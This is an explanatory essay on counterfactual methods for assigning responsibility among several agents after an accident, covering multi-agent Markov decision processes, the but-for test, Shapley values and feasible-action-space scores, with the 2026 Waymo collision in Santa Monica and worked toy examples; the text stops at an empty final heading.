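# Constructing alternative outcomes to assign responsibility among several agents

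## From one recorded run to a question about responsibility

When several agents act together and something goes wrong, an investigator often has to work out who was responsible from a single recording. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian, a robot or a piece of software. One method is to construct counterfactual worlds, in which some of the agents act differently, and compare their outcomes with the recorded one. Researchers in game theory, causal modelling, traffic safety and artificial intelligence have developed versions of this method. The difficulty is that the alternatives never took place, so two investigators who agree on everything in the recording can still construct different ones.

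On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had video from a school surveillance camera and from the taxi. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and quickly crossed the road midblock, between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead. The taxi, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but struck her. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. As of March 2026, the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

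Waymo had offered its own comparison within days. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a computer model predicted that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, proposed a different hypothetical driver, a careful one who would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off before a panic stop became necessary, or would have taken another route. The federal road-safety regulator is investigating a question close to Koopman's, whether the car exercised appropriate caution. In the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

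Many other alternatives are possible. The taxi could have been doing 15 mph, the limit in a zone that ended some 40 feet before the point of impact. The girl could have waited, or got out on the school's side of the street. The choice of alternative affects how the car is judged, because in Waymo's the collision still happens, and harder, while in Koopman's it may not happen at all. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including whatever the girl was doing before she emerged. The board's account has since supplied some of those details, and it places the SUV in a queue, although the regulator's document had described it as double-parked. Such details help establish what happened, but they don't settle whether to compare the taxi with Waymo's driver or Koopman's.

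### A format for real and invented events

To compare a real course of events with an invented one, an investigator needs to write both in the same form. The usual form is the multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP), which Boutilier (1996) proposed in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general model for planning by several agents. An MMDP divides time into steps, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps it covers. At each step, a joint state describes everything relevant about all the agents, such as where every road user is. Each agent then picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. A transition function gives the probability Pr(s′ | s, a) that joint state s and joint action a will lead to joint state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and joint action, so the state must include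 anything from the past that still matters.

Boutilier studies cooperation, so the agents share a utility function. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) want to explain accidents in *Who is Responsible?*, so they leave out utility and mark some joint states as unsafe. Once the agents enter an unsafe state, they never return to a safe one. In the paper's running example, four vehicles share a two-lane road divided into eight cells. A joint state lists each vehicle's cell, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 joint states. A state is unsafe if any two vehicles occupy the same cell.

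A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Niu and colleagues use deterministic policies, which fix one action for each joint state and time step. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic let an agent randomise in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). The observed trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and joint actions, s⁰, a⁰, s¹, a¹, …, sᵀ, where sᵀ is the unsafe state that prompted the investigation.

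Setting up the notation involves judgement, for example in choosing the horizon. For their simulated crashes, Niu and colleagues collect the last ten seconds of video before the impact. At a steady 17 mph a car covers about 250 feet in that time, which is enough for a slower approach but not for a different route across town. An investigator who used the same window in Santa Monica would have ruled out the different route, which is half of Koopman's suggestion, before comparing anything.

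### What one trajectory leaves out

A trajectory contains one action per agent per step. A policy for the four-vehicle road has to cover 4,096 joint states at every step, and a run of ten steps visits at most eleven of them. The recording has no information about the other states, which an alternative enters as soon as anything changes. If the taxi had come up the street at 10 mph, the girl would have seen a slower car at a different distance. She might have waited, or run anyway with more time to get across. Niu and colleagues name this as their main obstacle, because they have one trajectory that ended badly and no information on how the agents would have behaved after other actions. If an agent is a piece of software, an investigator may be able to run it again in the new situation, but this is impossible with a child.

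Chance is a second source of uncertainty, and it remains even if every policy is known. Mu and Najib (2026) give an example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. Two autonomous vehicles, A1 and A2, approach an uncontrolled junction in snow, and each can brake or not. If neither brakes, they crash. If A1 brakes, it still has a 0.2 chance of sliding on, while for A2 the chance is 0.6. Only one vehicle needs to stop to prevent the crash.

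Suppose that neither braked and they crashed. Would they have crashed if A1 had braked? The transition probabilities give a 0.8 chance that they would not. In this run, A1 would either have stopped or slid, but the recording can't show which because A1 never braked. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) make the general point in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that an investigator can know the full distribution over next states and still be unable to infer which state would have followed in a particular run. They address this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that represents chance with separate noise variables, but this requires further assumptions.

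### The but-for test

The but-for test is the standard starting point for identifying causes. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Similarly, a set of actions is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened had the agents taken none of them, and no smaller subset meets this condition.

Sets matter because agents can block an outcome jointly when none of them can block it alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe American states in which a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, reversing only one refusal would not prevent the execution, but reversing both would. The pair of refusals is therefore a but-for cause, though neither refusal is one alone. This result is open to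 dispute, as are several other results of the test.

Jiang and Naumov also tell a true story. Naumov's uncle, in his first car, came to a junction as the light turned yellow, and braked. The lorry behind smashed into him, broke his neck and pushed the car through the junction. (He recovered.) They set the case out as a table of two agents with two actions each:

| Uncle | Lorry driver brakes | Lorry driver continues |
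|---|---|---|
| brakes | collision | collision |
| continues | no collision | no collision |

The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver's choice makes no difference anywhere in the table. The uncle's braking is therefore a but-for cause, while the lorry driver's action is not. Jiang and Naumov apply a more demanding test, in which an agent is responsible only if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. The verdict is the same, because the uncle had such an action available and the lorry driver did not.

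Most people will find it odd to hold the driver in front responsible for a rear-end collision. This is largely because the table starts when the light turns yellow, and by then the lorry is already too close. If the table included an earlier choice to follow at a distance that guarantees room to stop, the lorry driver would also be responsible under the same test.

The rest of the oddity concerns how much blame the uncle deserved. Jiang and Naumov remark that, as a nuclear physicist, he must have known how much more inertia a lorry has than a car, but they also say that he braked because he was trying to obey the law. Causal responsibility concerns whether an agent's action made a difference to the outcome. Blame also depends on what the agent believed, could foresee and could reasonably have done, and theories of blame disagree about how.

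### Dividing a crash between two vehicles

The but-for test sorts actions into causes and non-causes. To say how much each agent contributed, many authors turn to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, records, became a central concept in the theory of cooperative games. It needs one ingredient, a function v that assigns a number to every group S of agents. With n agents in the full set N, the value for agent i is

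φᵢ = Σ (over all S ⊆ N∖{i}) |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The last bracket is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount by which v changes when i joins S. If the agents join one at a time, there are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the members of S come before i. The fraction in front weights the contribution by the share of orders in which this happens. The formula therefore averages the agent's marginal contribution over all possible orders.

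Mu and Najib use the snowy junction to ask how to divide responsibility when neither vehicle brakes. They let v(S) be the probability of a crash if the members of S do what they actually did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking.

| Sticks to not braking | Brakes instead | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | neither | 1 |
| A1 | A2 | 0.6 |
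| A2 | A1 | 0.2 |
| neither | A1 and A2 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

With two agents, both weights equal ½. A1 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. A2 raises it from 0.12 to 0.2 if it joins first, and from 0.6 to 1 if it joins second.

φ₁ = ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

φ₂ = ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both vehicles brake, and it is assigned to neither. A1 gets the larger share because it would have been more likely to stop if it had braked. That is defensible as a measure of wasted opportunity, but it also means poor brakes reduce a vehicle's share. If A2 slides so easily because its owner neglected the tyres, the neglect happened before the model begins, so its only effect on the calculation is to lower A2's share.

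Authors differ on two details of this calculation. The first is how they define the group. Mu and Najib's group consists of the agents that keep to their actual behaviour, while Niu and colleagues' consists of the agents whose actions change in the counterfactual world, called the deviating group from here on. Adding a member to the deviating group can only lower the probability of disaster or leave it unchanged. Under this definition, the values for the junction become −0.64 and −0.24, the same sizes as before with the sign reversed. The second detail is what they score. Mu and Najib score a pair of strategies, whether or not a crash follows. This makes no difference when both vehicles are certain not to brake, because the crash is then certain too. If each had braked half the time, the score would describe the risk the two strategies created together, and an investigator with one recorded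 crash would still have to work out responsibility for that crash.

The Shapley value is appealing because it leaves little room for discretion in dividing responsibility. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) restate for MMDPs a known theorem that it is the only method that makes the shares add up to the whole, gives equal shares to agents with equal contributions, and never lowers an agent's share when its marginal contributions rise. The theorem takes v as given, so the discretion lies in constructing the probabilities in the third column of the table.

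### Four choices in every construction

Anyone who builds such alternatives, for a junction on paper or a street in Santa Monica, has to settle four things.

1. What the deviating agents do instead: Mu and Najib give them the action that makes a crash least likely, while Waymo gave the car the reactions of an attentive human.
2. How to treat chance: an investigator can draw it afresh, so that the ice is as likely to hold as it ever was, or can keep whatever luck the recording reveals.
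3. What the other agents do: they can repeat their recorded actions, as the girl does if Waymo's "same situation" includes her run into the road, or they can respond to what has changed.
4. How to turn the outcomes into a verdict: the junction's four probabilities yield 0.64 and 0.24 by the Shapley value, and no responsible party at all by Jiang and Naumov's test, since neither vehicle had an action that guaranteed avoidance.

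## Replaying one moment while some agents switch to a safe policy

Niu and colleagues settle these choices by changing one moment at a time. They presented their method at the International Conference on Assured Autonomy in October 2024 as a way to automate accident investigation. The method measures how much danger would have remained at each stage if some agents had acted as safely as possible while the rest did what they actually did. Working through simple cases by hand reveals several easily missed consequences of the definitions, including one that can make most of the recording irrelevant to the score.

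### Building one counterfactual world

The investigator picks a stage t of the observed trajectory and a deviating group D, then builds the alternative in four steps.

1. Reset the joint state to sᵗ, the one observed at stage t.
2. Let the members of D act on a safe policy, which minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state from stage t onwards.
3. Make every other agent replay the action it took at stage t.
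4. From stage t + 1 to the end, let all the agents, deviating or not, follow a joint safe policy.

On the four-vehicle road, the world for stage 0 and D = {1} starts with all four vehicles in their recorded cells. Vehicle 1 is free to do something new, while vehicles 2, 3 and 4 repeat their first moves. After that, all four cooperate to avoid a collision. Four vehicles can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, so the investigator builds 16 worlds for every stage.

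Step 4 fills the gap in the recording by assuming perfect behaviour after the change. This also isolates the actions at stage t, because any remaining risk can't come from later mistakes. But it is strange to assume that everyone in real traffic becomes perfectly careful and coordinated one moment after the change.

The deviating agents also act on knowledge they may not have had. The minimisation takes the replayed actions as given, so a deviating driver chooses the best response to what the others are doing at that instant. Whoever chooses the safe policy has to decide whether agents should be held to that standard.

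### Computing the remaining risk

For each world, rₜ(D) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state by the end of the run. To compute it, Niu and colleagues define Q(s, a, k) as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps if the agents are in joint state s, take joint action a now, and act as safely as possible afterwards.

Q(s, a, 0) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if it is not

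Q(s, a, k) = Σ (over all s′) Pr(s′ | s, a) × min (over all a′) Q(s′, a′, k − 1), for k ≥ 1

The second line works backwards from the end. For every joint state that might come next, it takes the risk of the safest joint action, then averages these risks, weighting each by the probability of its state. Once the whole table is filled in, the investigator finds rₜ(D) by looking up the entries for the observed state sᵗ with T − t steps left. The agents outside D keep their recorded actions, and the members of D take whichever actions give the lowest entry.

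If several actions are equally safe, it doesn't matter which of them the members choose, because the calculation uses only the risk. The investigator therefore doesn't have to specify exactly what a careful driver would have done. But the table stops at T, the time of the recorded impact, so an action that only delays the collision until T + 1 counts as preventing it, unless the investigator runs the alternatives for longer than the recording.

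### From risks to scores

The next step adds up the risks over all the stages.

u(D) = r₀(D) + r₁(D) + … + rₜ₌ᵀ₋₁(D)

The value u is a sum of probabilities, not a probability itself, and can be as high as 10 in a run of ten stages. Adding a member to D never raises u, because the new member could always choose the action it took in the recording.

The Shapley formula from the previous section, with u in place of v and D in place of S, then divides the reduction in u among the agents. It gives agent i a value φᵢ, and the agent's final score, which Niu and colleagues call the degree of responsibility, is

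ψᵢ = φᵢ / Σ (over all agents j) φⱼ

Every φ is zero or negative, so the minus signs cancel in the division, which leaves scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

Niu and colleagues print a formula with a nonstandard weight. The standard weight is 1/n divided by the binomial coefficient "n − 1 choose |D|". Theirs replaces that coefficient with "n choose n − |D| − 1", which multiplies the standard weight by (|D| + 1)/n. This gives too little weight to what an agent adds to a small group, and normalising doesn't correct it because the factor varies with the size of the group. At the snowy junction, the standard shares are 0.73 and 0.27 after normalising, while the printed weight would give 0.76 and 0.24. The printed weight is probably a slip, since the accompanying text describes an average over all possible joining orders, which only the standard weight produces. All the calculations below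 use the standard weight.

### Two different cases with the same score

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. They collide only if both go, and both do. Now suppose two operators each open a valve that feeds a tank, and the tank overflows if either valve is open. Each case has a single stage, so u(D) is the risk at that stage.

| Deviating group | Risk at the crossing | Risk at the tank |
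|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 1 |
| first agent only | 0 | 1 |
| second agent only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

For the first driver and the first operator, the Shapley values are

φ (driver) = ½ (0 − 1) + ½ (0 − 0) = −0.5

φ (operator) = ½ (1 − 1) + ½ (0 − 1) = −0.5

The second driver and the second operator get the same values, so every score is 0.5.

The but-for test gives different results in the two cases. Each driver is a but-for cause, because the collision would not have happened if that driver had waited. Neither operator alone is a but-for cause, because the other valve would have flooded the tank anyway. Only the two openings together pass the test. In the Shapley calculation, the whole reduction in risk is credited to the first driver to switch to the safe policy at the crossing, but to the second operator to switch at the tank. Averaging over both orders removes this difference.

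An equal split is reasonable in both cases because the two agents are interchangeable. But an investigator can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether one agent's caution would have been enough. The middle two rows of the table show this, so the individual risks are worth publishing alongside the scores.

### Why earlier recklessness can drop out

If transitions are deterministic, meaning that a given joint state and joint action always lead to the same next state, only one stage of the recording affects the score.

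Every risk is now either 0 or 1. Let V(t) be the risk if all the agents had acted as safely as possible from stage t onwards, starting from where they actually were. If everyone deviates at stage t, the risk is V(t) by definition. If nobody deviates, the replayed actions take the agents to the next observed state, and they act safely from there, so the risk is V(t + 1).

Adding members never raises the risk, so V(t) can't be greater than V(t + 1). The last value, V(T), is 1 because the run ended in an unsafe state. The sequence therefore consists of some number of 0s followed by 1s. Let t* be the stage of the last 0.

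Before t*, the risk is 0 even if nobody deviates, so it is 0 for every other group too. After t*, the risk is 1 even if everybody deviates, so it is 1 for every smaller group. Group membership makes no difference in either period, so those stages cancel out of every marginal contribution. This leaves only t*, the last stage at which joint safe play could still have prevented the harm.

In the rear-end collision from the previous section, extending the table back to the moment when the lorry driver chose a following distance made him responsible too. Suppose the run now has two stages. The lorry closes the gap at stage 0, and the uncle brakes at stage 1.

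| Deviating group | Risk at stage 0 | Risk at stage 1 | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| uncle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorry driver | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column contains only zeros because the uncle would have driven on if he had acted safely at stage 1. The uncle scores 1, and the lorry driver scores 0 no matter how recklessly he closed the gap. Adding more of the past does not change these scores.

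Koopman's criticism of the Waymo taxi concerns this sort of earlier choice. If, in a deterministic model, the taxi was already too close to stop when the girl stepped into the road, she would receive the entire score, because until that moment she could still have waited. The taxi's speed on a street with other children nearby would not count against it.

Adding chance weakens this result but does not remove it. Suppose that following so closely leaves a 0.1 probability of a collision even if the uncle drives on. At stage 0, the risk is 0.1 if the lorry driver replays his action and 0 if he deviates. At stage 1, the risk is 1 if the uncle brakes and 0.1 if he drives on. The uncle's score becomes 0.9 and the lorry driver's becomes 0.1. The lorry driver is now held responsible for tailgating, but only for the risk that would have remained even if everyone had behaved perfectly afterwards.

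### When there is no score

The normalised score is undefined if no group of agents could have changed the risk at any stage, because every φ is then 0 and the final division is 0/0.

The score can be undefined even in ordinary cases. Suppose both vehicles at the snowy junction braked, slid, and crashed into each other. Braking was already the safest action for each, so the risk is 0.12 whichever group deviates, and the score is undefined. This can also happen when the recording starts too late. If the model of the rear-end collision began just after the uncle braked, no available action would have prevented the impact, and the investigator would get no score for either driver.

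Mu and Najib avoid the problem by not normalising. They assign each vehicle a responsibility of 0 for the crash when both brake, which is more useful than no answer. Their scores also reflect how much the agents could have achieved. In another example, a car at a T-junction turns left and is certain to arrive late, whereas turning right would have left a 0.2 probability of lateness. They assign the car a responsibility of 0.8. A normalised score would be 1, and it would still be 1 if turning right had reduced the probability of lateness by only one percentage point. Normalised scores can therefore rank the agents within one accident, but they can't show whether one accident was more avoidable than another.

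### Three crashes in a simulator

Niu and colleagues tried the method on three crashes from the US road-safety regulator's records, which describe the vehicles' movements and the critical events just before impact. They recreated each crash in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, so the ten-second trajectories are reconstructions.

To turn each scene into an MMDP, they divided the road into cells as long as a vehicle and as wide as a lane. In each state, a vehicle had at most four deterministic actions: move straight ahead, move forward and left, move forward and right, or stop.

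| Crash | Cells | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while a second car drives alongside | 12 | first car 1, second car 0 |
| A car finishing a U-turn collides with a motorcycle; an SUV is in the motorcycle's lane | 8 | car 0.5, SUV 0, motorcycle 0.5 |
| An SUV leaving a petrol station merges into a truck's lane and they collide | 9 | SUV 1, truck 0 |

Since the moves are deterministic, each of these scores depends on a single stage. If stopping keeps a car in its current cell, that stage is the last one before impact in the first two crashes, because a car that can stop instantly can always avoid entering the next cell. In that case, most of the ten seconds of data has no effect on the scores.

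The scores also follow a simple rule. If k agents could each have prevented the harm alone at t*, and no group could have prevented it without at least one of them, each of the k scores 1/k. This is because the first of them to join gets credit for the whole reduction in risk, and each is first in equally many joining orders. For example, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the harm by stopping, so each scores 0.5. Listing the individual but-for causes and dividing 1 equally among them would give the same scores, so these experiments don't show what the Shapley value adds. They also don't show which weight Niu and colleagues used, because the standard and printed weights agree in all three cases.

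*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a related model, which also starts from a recorded failing run. In its "optimistic" version, the side trying to stay safe controls the states that are neither on the recorded run nor under the group's own control. Every actor then scores either 0 or the same constant. In the "pessimistic" version, which the paper focuses on as the more interesting of the two, the opposing side controls those states. The safe continuation in Niu and colleagues' method is optimistic in much the same way, although their agents can get unequal scores when they move simultaneously.

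The scores may seem wrong because the calculation ignores right of way. A motorcyclist who was riding in lane gets the same score as the driver who made a U-turn across the road, because either could have stopped. The truck driver, who was also keeping to a lane, gets a lower score, but only because the model gives the truck no alternative action, so its choice can't change anything. If the model had allowed the truck to stop, and stopping had prevented the collision, the truck and the SUV would have scored 0.5 each. The scores therefore depend heavily on the list of available actions, which the investigator writes before constructing any counterfactual worlds.

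### Screening agents one at a time

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the full calculation becomes intractable as the number of agents grows. The number of groups doubles with each additional agent, and the Q table must cover every combination of joint state and joint action. For the four-vehicle road, with four actions per vehicle and ten steps, the table has about 10.5 million entries, and a fifth vehicle would multiply that by 32.

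To reduce the number of groups, the algorithm screens the agents before the Shapley calculation. For each agent and each stage, it holds everyone else to their recorded actions and searches for an alternative action that would have lowered the risk by at least a threshold ε. An agent with such an action at any stage goes on a list of potentially responsible agents, and the Shapley calculation considers only groups drawn from that list. If 3 of 20 vehicles pass the screen, the number of groups for each of them falls from 524,288 to 4. The Q table stays the same size, however, because the screening relies on it.

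The screen misses agents who can only prevent harm together, because it tests each agent individually. At the tank, closing one valve while the other stays open leaves the risk at 1, so both operators fail the test. The list is then empty, and neither operator gets a score. The full calculation gives them 0.5 each.

The screen can also distort the result without any sign of failure, as a slightly bigger tank example shows. Suppose water flows through either of two feeder valves and then through a main valve, and three operators have each opened one valve. Closing the main valve would have prevented the overflow, and so would closing both feeders. The main operator makes the difference in four of the six possible joining orders, and each feeder operator makes the difference in one.

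| Operator | Full calculation | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| main valve | 0.67 | 1 |
| first feeder | 0.17 | 0 |
| second feeder | 0.17 | 0 |

This problem arises whenever transitions are deterministic. The agents that pass the screen are exactly those that could have prevented the harm alone at t*, and each gets an equal share of the score. An investigator who wants that result doesn't need to compute the Shapley value. Testing pairs as well as individuals would identify the valve operators, but the pairwise test would fail in the same way for a tank with three independent inlets.

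### Ignoring distant agents

Niu and colleagues' other shortcut reduces the size of the Q table. They arrange the agents in a network, where each agent's next state depends on its own action, its present state and its neighbours' present states. They then assume what they call exponential decay, which means that changing the states and actions of agents more than k links away from agent i changes Q by at most cγᵏ⁺¹, where c is a positive constant and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, for instance, each additional link halves the bound.

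Under this assumption, an investigator can calculate a local version of Q from the agents within k links, averaging over the possible states and actions of all other agents. Niu and colleagues state a bound on the resulting error in φᵢ, and this bound shrinks at the same exponential rate as k grows. They justify the assumption with the example of several vehicles hitting an obstacle, where a vehicle far from the collision is unlikely to be responsible.

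That is plausible for a single collision, but the paper's definition counts a collision between any two vehicles on the four-vehicle road as unsafe. A crash between two distant vehicles therefore takes Q from 0 to 1, regardless of what happens near agent i. To allow for this, the bound would have to be at least 1, which is useless because the error in a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. To benefit from the shortcut, an investigator would need to narrow "unsafe" to the crash in question.

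Another problem is that the printed bound has no factor for the number of stages, T. Because u adds up T separately approximated risks, their errors can accumulate, and a direct derivation gives a bound that grows with T. The conference paper leaves the proofs to an extended version, so it doesn't explain why the factor would be unnecessary.

### Constructions that count earlier actions

Two papers from 2026, neither of which cites Niu and colleagues, change more of the run, so earlier actions can count even when nothing is random. Mu and Najib compare entire strategies. For the rear-end collision, their method would consider one run in which the lorry driver never closes the gap and another in which the uncle never brakes. Either change prevents the crash, so each driver's share is 0.5, compared with 0 and 1 when the investigator changes one moment at a time.

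Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, go further by treating every action at every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. They replay some of the recorded actions, replace all the others with actions that experts have labelled as safe, and simulate the run again. Closing the gap and braking are both necessary for the rear-end collision, so each action would get half the responsibility.

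Their experiments suggest that early actions can matter a lot. In one, ten agents powered by language models decide whether to work and consume in a simulated economy called EconAgent. Tang and colleagues looked at runs that ended in a surge of uncertainty about inflation, and measured how much of each run remained when the accumulated scores passed 90% of the threshold for such an event. With four of the five language models they tested, an average of over 60% of the run remained. The average was at most about 22% in a simulated financial market and close to zero in a simulated social network.

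These figures can be trusted only as far as the scores identify the right actions. To check the scores, Tang and colleagues replaced the three highest-scoring actions with safe ones and ran the simulation again. In EconAgent, this cut the final risk by 36% with GPT-4o mini but raised it by 32% with Qwen-Plus. That increase was still smaller than the 86% increase from replacing three actions at random.

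## Choosing what the agent should have done instead

To construct a counterfactual world, an investigator must replace the recorded action with another, and the choice of replacement alone can decide the verdict. For example, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him. If he had driven on, the collision would not have happened, but if he had braked a little more gently, the lorry might still have hit him. Both alternatives change the same action at the same moment, but his braking may count as a but-for cause only when the replacement is driving on.

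There are at least five standards for choosing the replacement action: the safest available action, the action a norm prescribes, the action a competent driver would take, no action, and the smallest change that would have avoided the outcome.

### The safest available action

Niu and colleagues' safe policy is based on this standard. The standard requires a full list of actions and the probabilities of their consequences. It also allows perfect hindsight, so an investigator can construct an alternative in which a car stops for a child whom nobody could yet have seen.

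The safest action can also be one that no sensible driver would take. Stopping suddenly on a motorway prevents a collision with the vehicle ahead, and the danger from behind is small if we assume everyone acts safely from the next stage onwards. The standard is lenient towards agents with few options, like the truck driver who scored 0 because the model gave the truck no alternative, and harsh towards agents with many. It is better suited to finding ways to prevent future crashes than to judging who drove badly.

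### The action a norm prescribes

Using a norm as the alternative holds agents only to what the rules or customs of the road expected of them. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) builds a score called FeAR on this idea. Each agent has a default action for the situation, called its "Move de Rigueur", and these defaults must be chosen so that nobody collides if everybody follows them. FeAR measures how much an agent's departure from its default reduced another agent's options.

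The agents live on a grid. Each can stay put or move one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 actions. An action is feasible for agent j if it doesn't lead to a collision, given what the others do. Let A be the recorded joint action, μᵢ the Move de Rigueur of agent i, and A[i ← μᵢ] the joint action in which i alone switches to it. If n(A, j) is the number of feasible actions that A leaves open to j, then

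FeARᵢⱼ = ( n(A[i ← μᵢ], j) − n(A, j) ) / ( n(A[i ← μᵢ], j) + ε )

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and George and colleagues limit the result to between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that i left j with no safe move. George and colleagues call i "assertive" towards j if the score is positive and "courteous" if it is negative. An agent also has a score for itself, FeARᵢᵢ, which is the number of its feasible actions divided by the number it would have had if everyone else had followed the norm, capped at 1.

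In the smallest example, two agents share a lane. Agent 1 is on the left, with two free cells behind it and one free cell between it and agent 2, which has four free cells to its right. Both move one cell to the right. If agent 1 had stayed put, agent 2 could have moved one cell left, stayed, or moved up to four cells right, which makes six feasible actions. By moving into the gap, agent 1 removes the move to the left and leaves five. Its score is therefore (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 if the norm is to stay put. Other norms give other scores for exactly the same movements:

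| Norm for both agents | Agent 1's effect on agent 2 | Agent 2's effect on agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| stay put | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| move one cell right | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 |
| move two cells right | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |

If traffic in the lane should keep moving, agent 2 is holding up the agent behind it, but if everyone should stand still, agent 1 is crowding the agent in front. The calculation doesn't determine which norm applies, so people who disagree about the norm will disagree about who was assertive.

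FeAR also doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. Suppose agent 2 moves left instead, and the two crash in the gap. Agent 1's score under the stay-put norm is still 0.17, because it depends on the moves that were open to agent 2, not the one it picked. The score measures how much agent 1 restricted agent 2's moves, which may or may not have contributed to the crash.

An agent that follows its Move de Rigueur always scores 0 towards others. Niu and colleagues' method gave a motorcyclist half the responsibility for a collision with a car making a U-turn. If the norm lets a rider in lane carry on, that motorcyclist would score 0 for riding on, even if they saw the car in plenty of time and decided not to brake. George and colleagues assume that all agents know their default moves, yet they criticise a rival scheme, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, partly because human drivers may not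 know its "proper responses" or be able to carry them out.

### From cells to continuous motion

Real road users move continuously rather than from cell to cell, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as an acceleration whose magnitude and direction stay constant over a short window. The calculation divides the possible accelerations into small patches and simulates where each patch would take the affected agent. A patch is feasible if none of its accelerations leads to a collision. The total size of the feasible patches replaces the count n in the formula.

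In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down. The norm is zero acceleration, so each should keep its speed and direction. The robot's turn shrinks the pedestrian's feasible space by 30%, a score of 0.3, while the pedestrian's slowing enlarges the robot's by 10%, a score of −0.1. But slowing down can be discourteous when two agents' paths cross, because the one that brakes can stay in the other's way for longer. In George and colleagues' example of this, braking scores 0.1 and speeding up scores −0.2.

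These numbers depend on how one measures the size of a patch. George and colleagues multiply its range of magnitudes by its range of directions. This gives gentle accelerations more weight than measuring the patch's area on a plot of forward against sideways acceleration. The robot mainly ruled out gentle accelerations, so its 0.3 would probably have been lower if they had measured area.

The norm matters as much here as it did on the grid. When one pedestrian walks head-on towards two others, a person who steps aside a little gets a negative score if the norm is to hold one's course. A person who swerves left but not far enough gets a positive score if the norm is to swerve well to the left.

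### Agents who have influence only together

Now suppose two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third, who is standing between them. The third has no feasible move, but each of the others scores 0, because the remaining one would still have hit the third. This is the tank with two open valves again. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, deal with it by switching a whole group G to the norm at once:

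FeAR(G, j) = ( n(A[G ← μ_G], j) − n(A, j) ) / ( n(A[G ← μ_G], j) + ε )

In the main example, a robot crosses the paths of seven pedestrians and crashes into four of them. The individual scores show the robot restricting only three pedestrians, while the group scores show that it helps to restrict all seven.

George and colleagues distinguish several kinds of influence. An agent has solo influence if it restricts another agent by itself. A group has coupled influence if its members restrict another agent together but each scores 0 alone. The influence of an agent or a group is mediated if it appears only after other agents have also switched to the norm. To identify these kinds of influence, an algorithm tests single agents, then pairs, then larger groups, and puts those that restrict the affected agent into a first tier. It then switches the whole first tier to the norm and places in lower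 tiers any agents or groups whose switch would open up still more moves.

Simulations covered three kinds of eight-agent scene, with 250 cases of each. Group effects were most common when every agent crossed a junction aggressively, and became rarer as the other agents got further from the affected one. Testing agents one at a time would therefore miss the most group effects in crowded scenes.

The tiers can still miss a group, because the algorithm begins by discarding every agent with a negative individual score. Suppose C would have ten feasible moves in an empty street, and A and B both block the same three, leaving seven. A's prescribed move would have blocked one other move instead. If only A had followed the norm, C would have had six moves, so A seems courteous and is discarded for its negative score. If only B had followed the norm, C would still have had seven, because A blocks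 the same three moves, so B scores 0. If both had followed it, C would have had nine. The group score is therefore (9 − 7)/9 = 0.22, but the algorithm lists nobody. Scoring every group would find this one, but quickly becomes impractical in larger scenes.

### What a competent driver would have done

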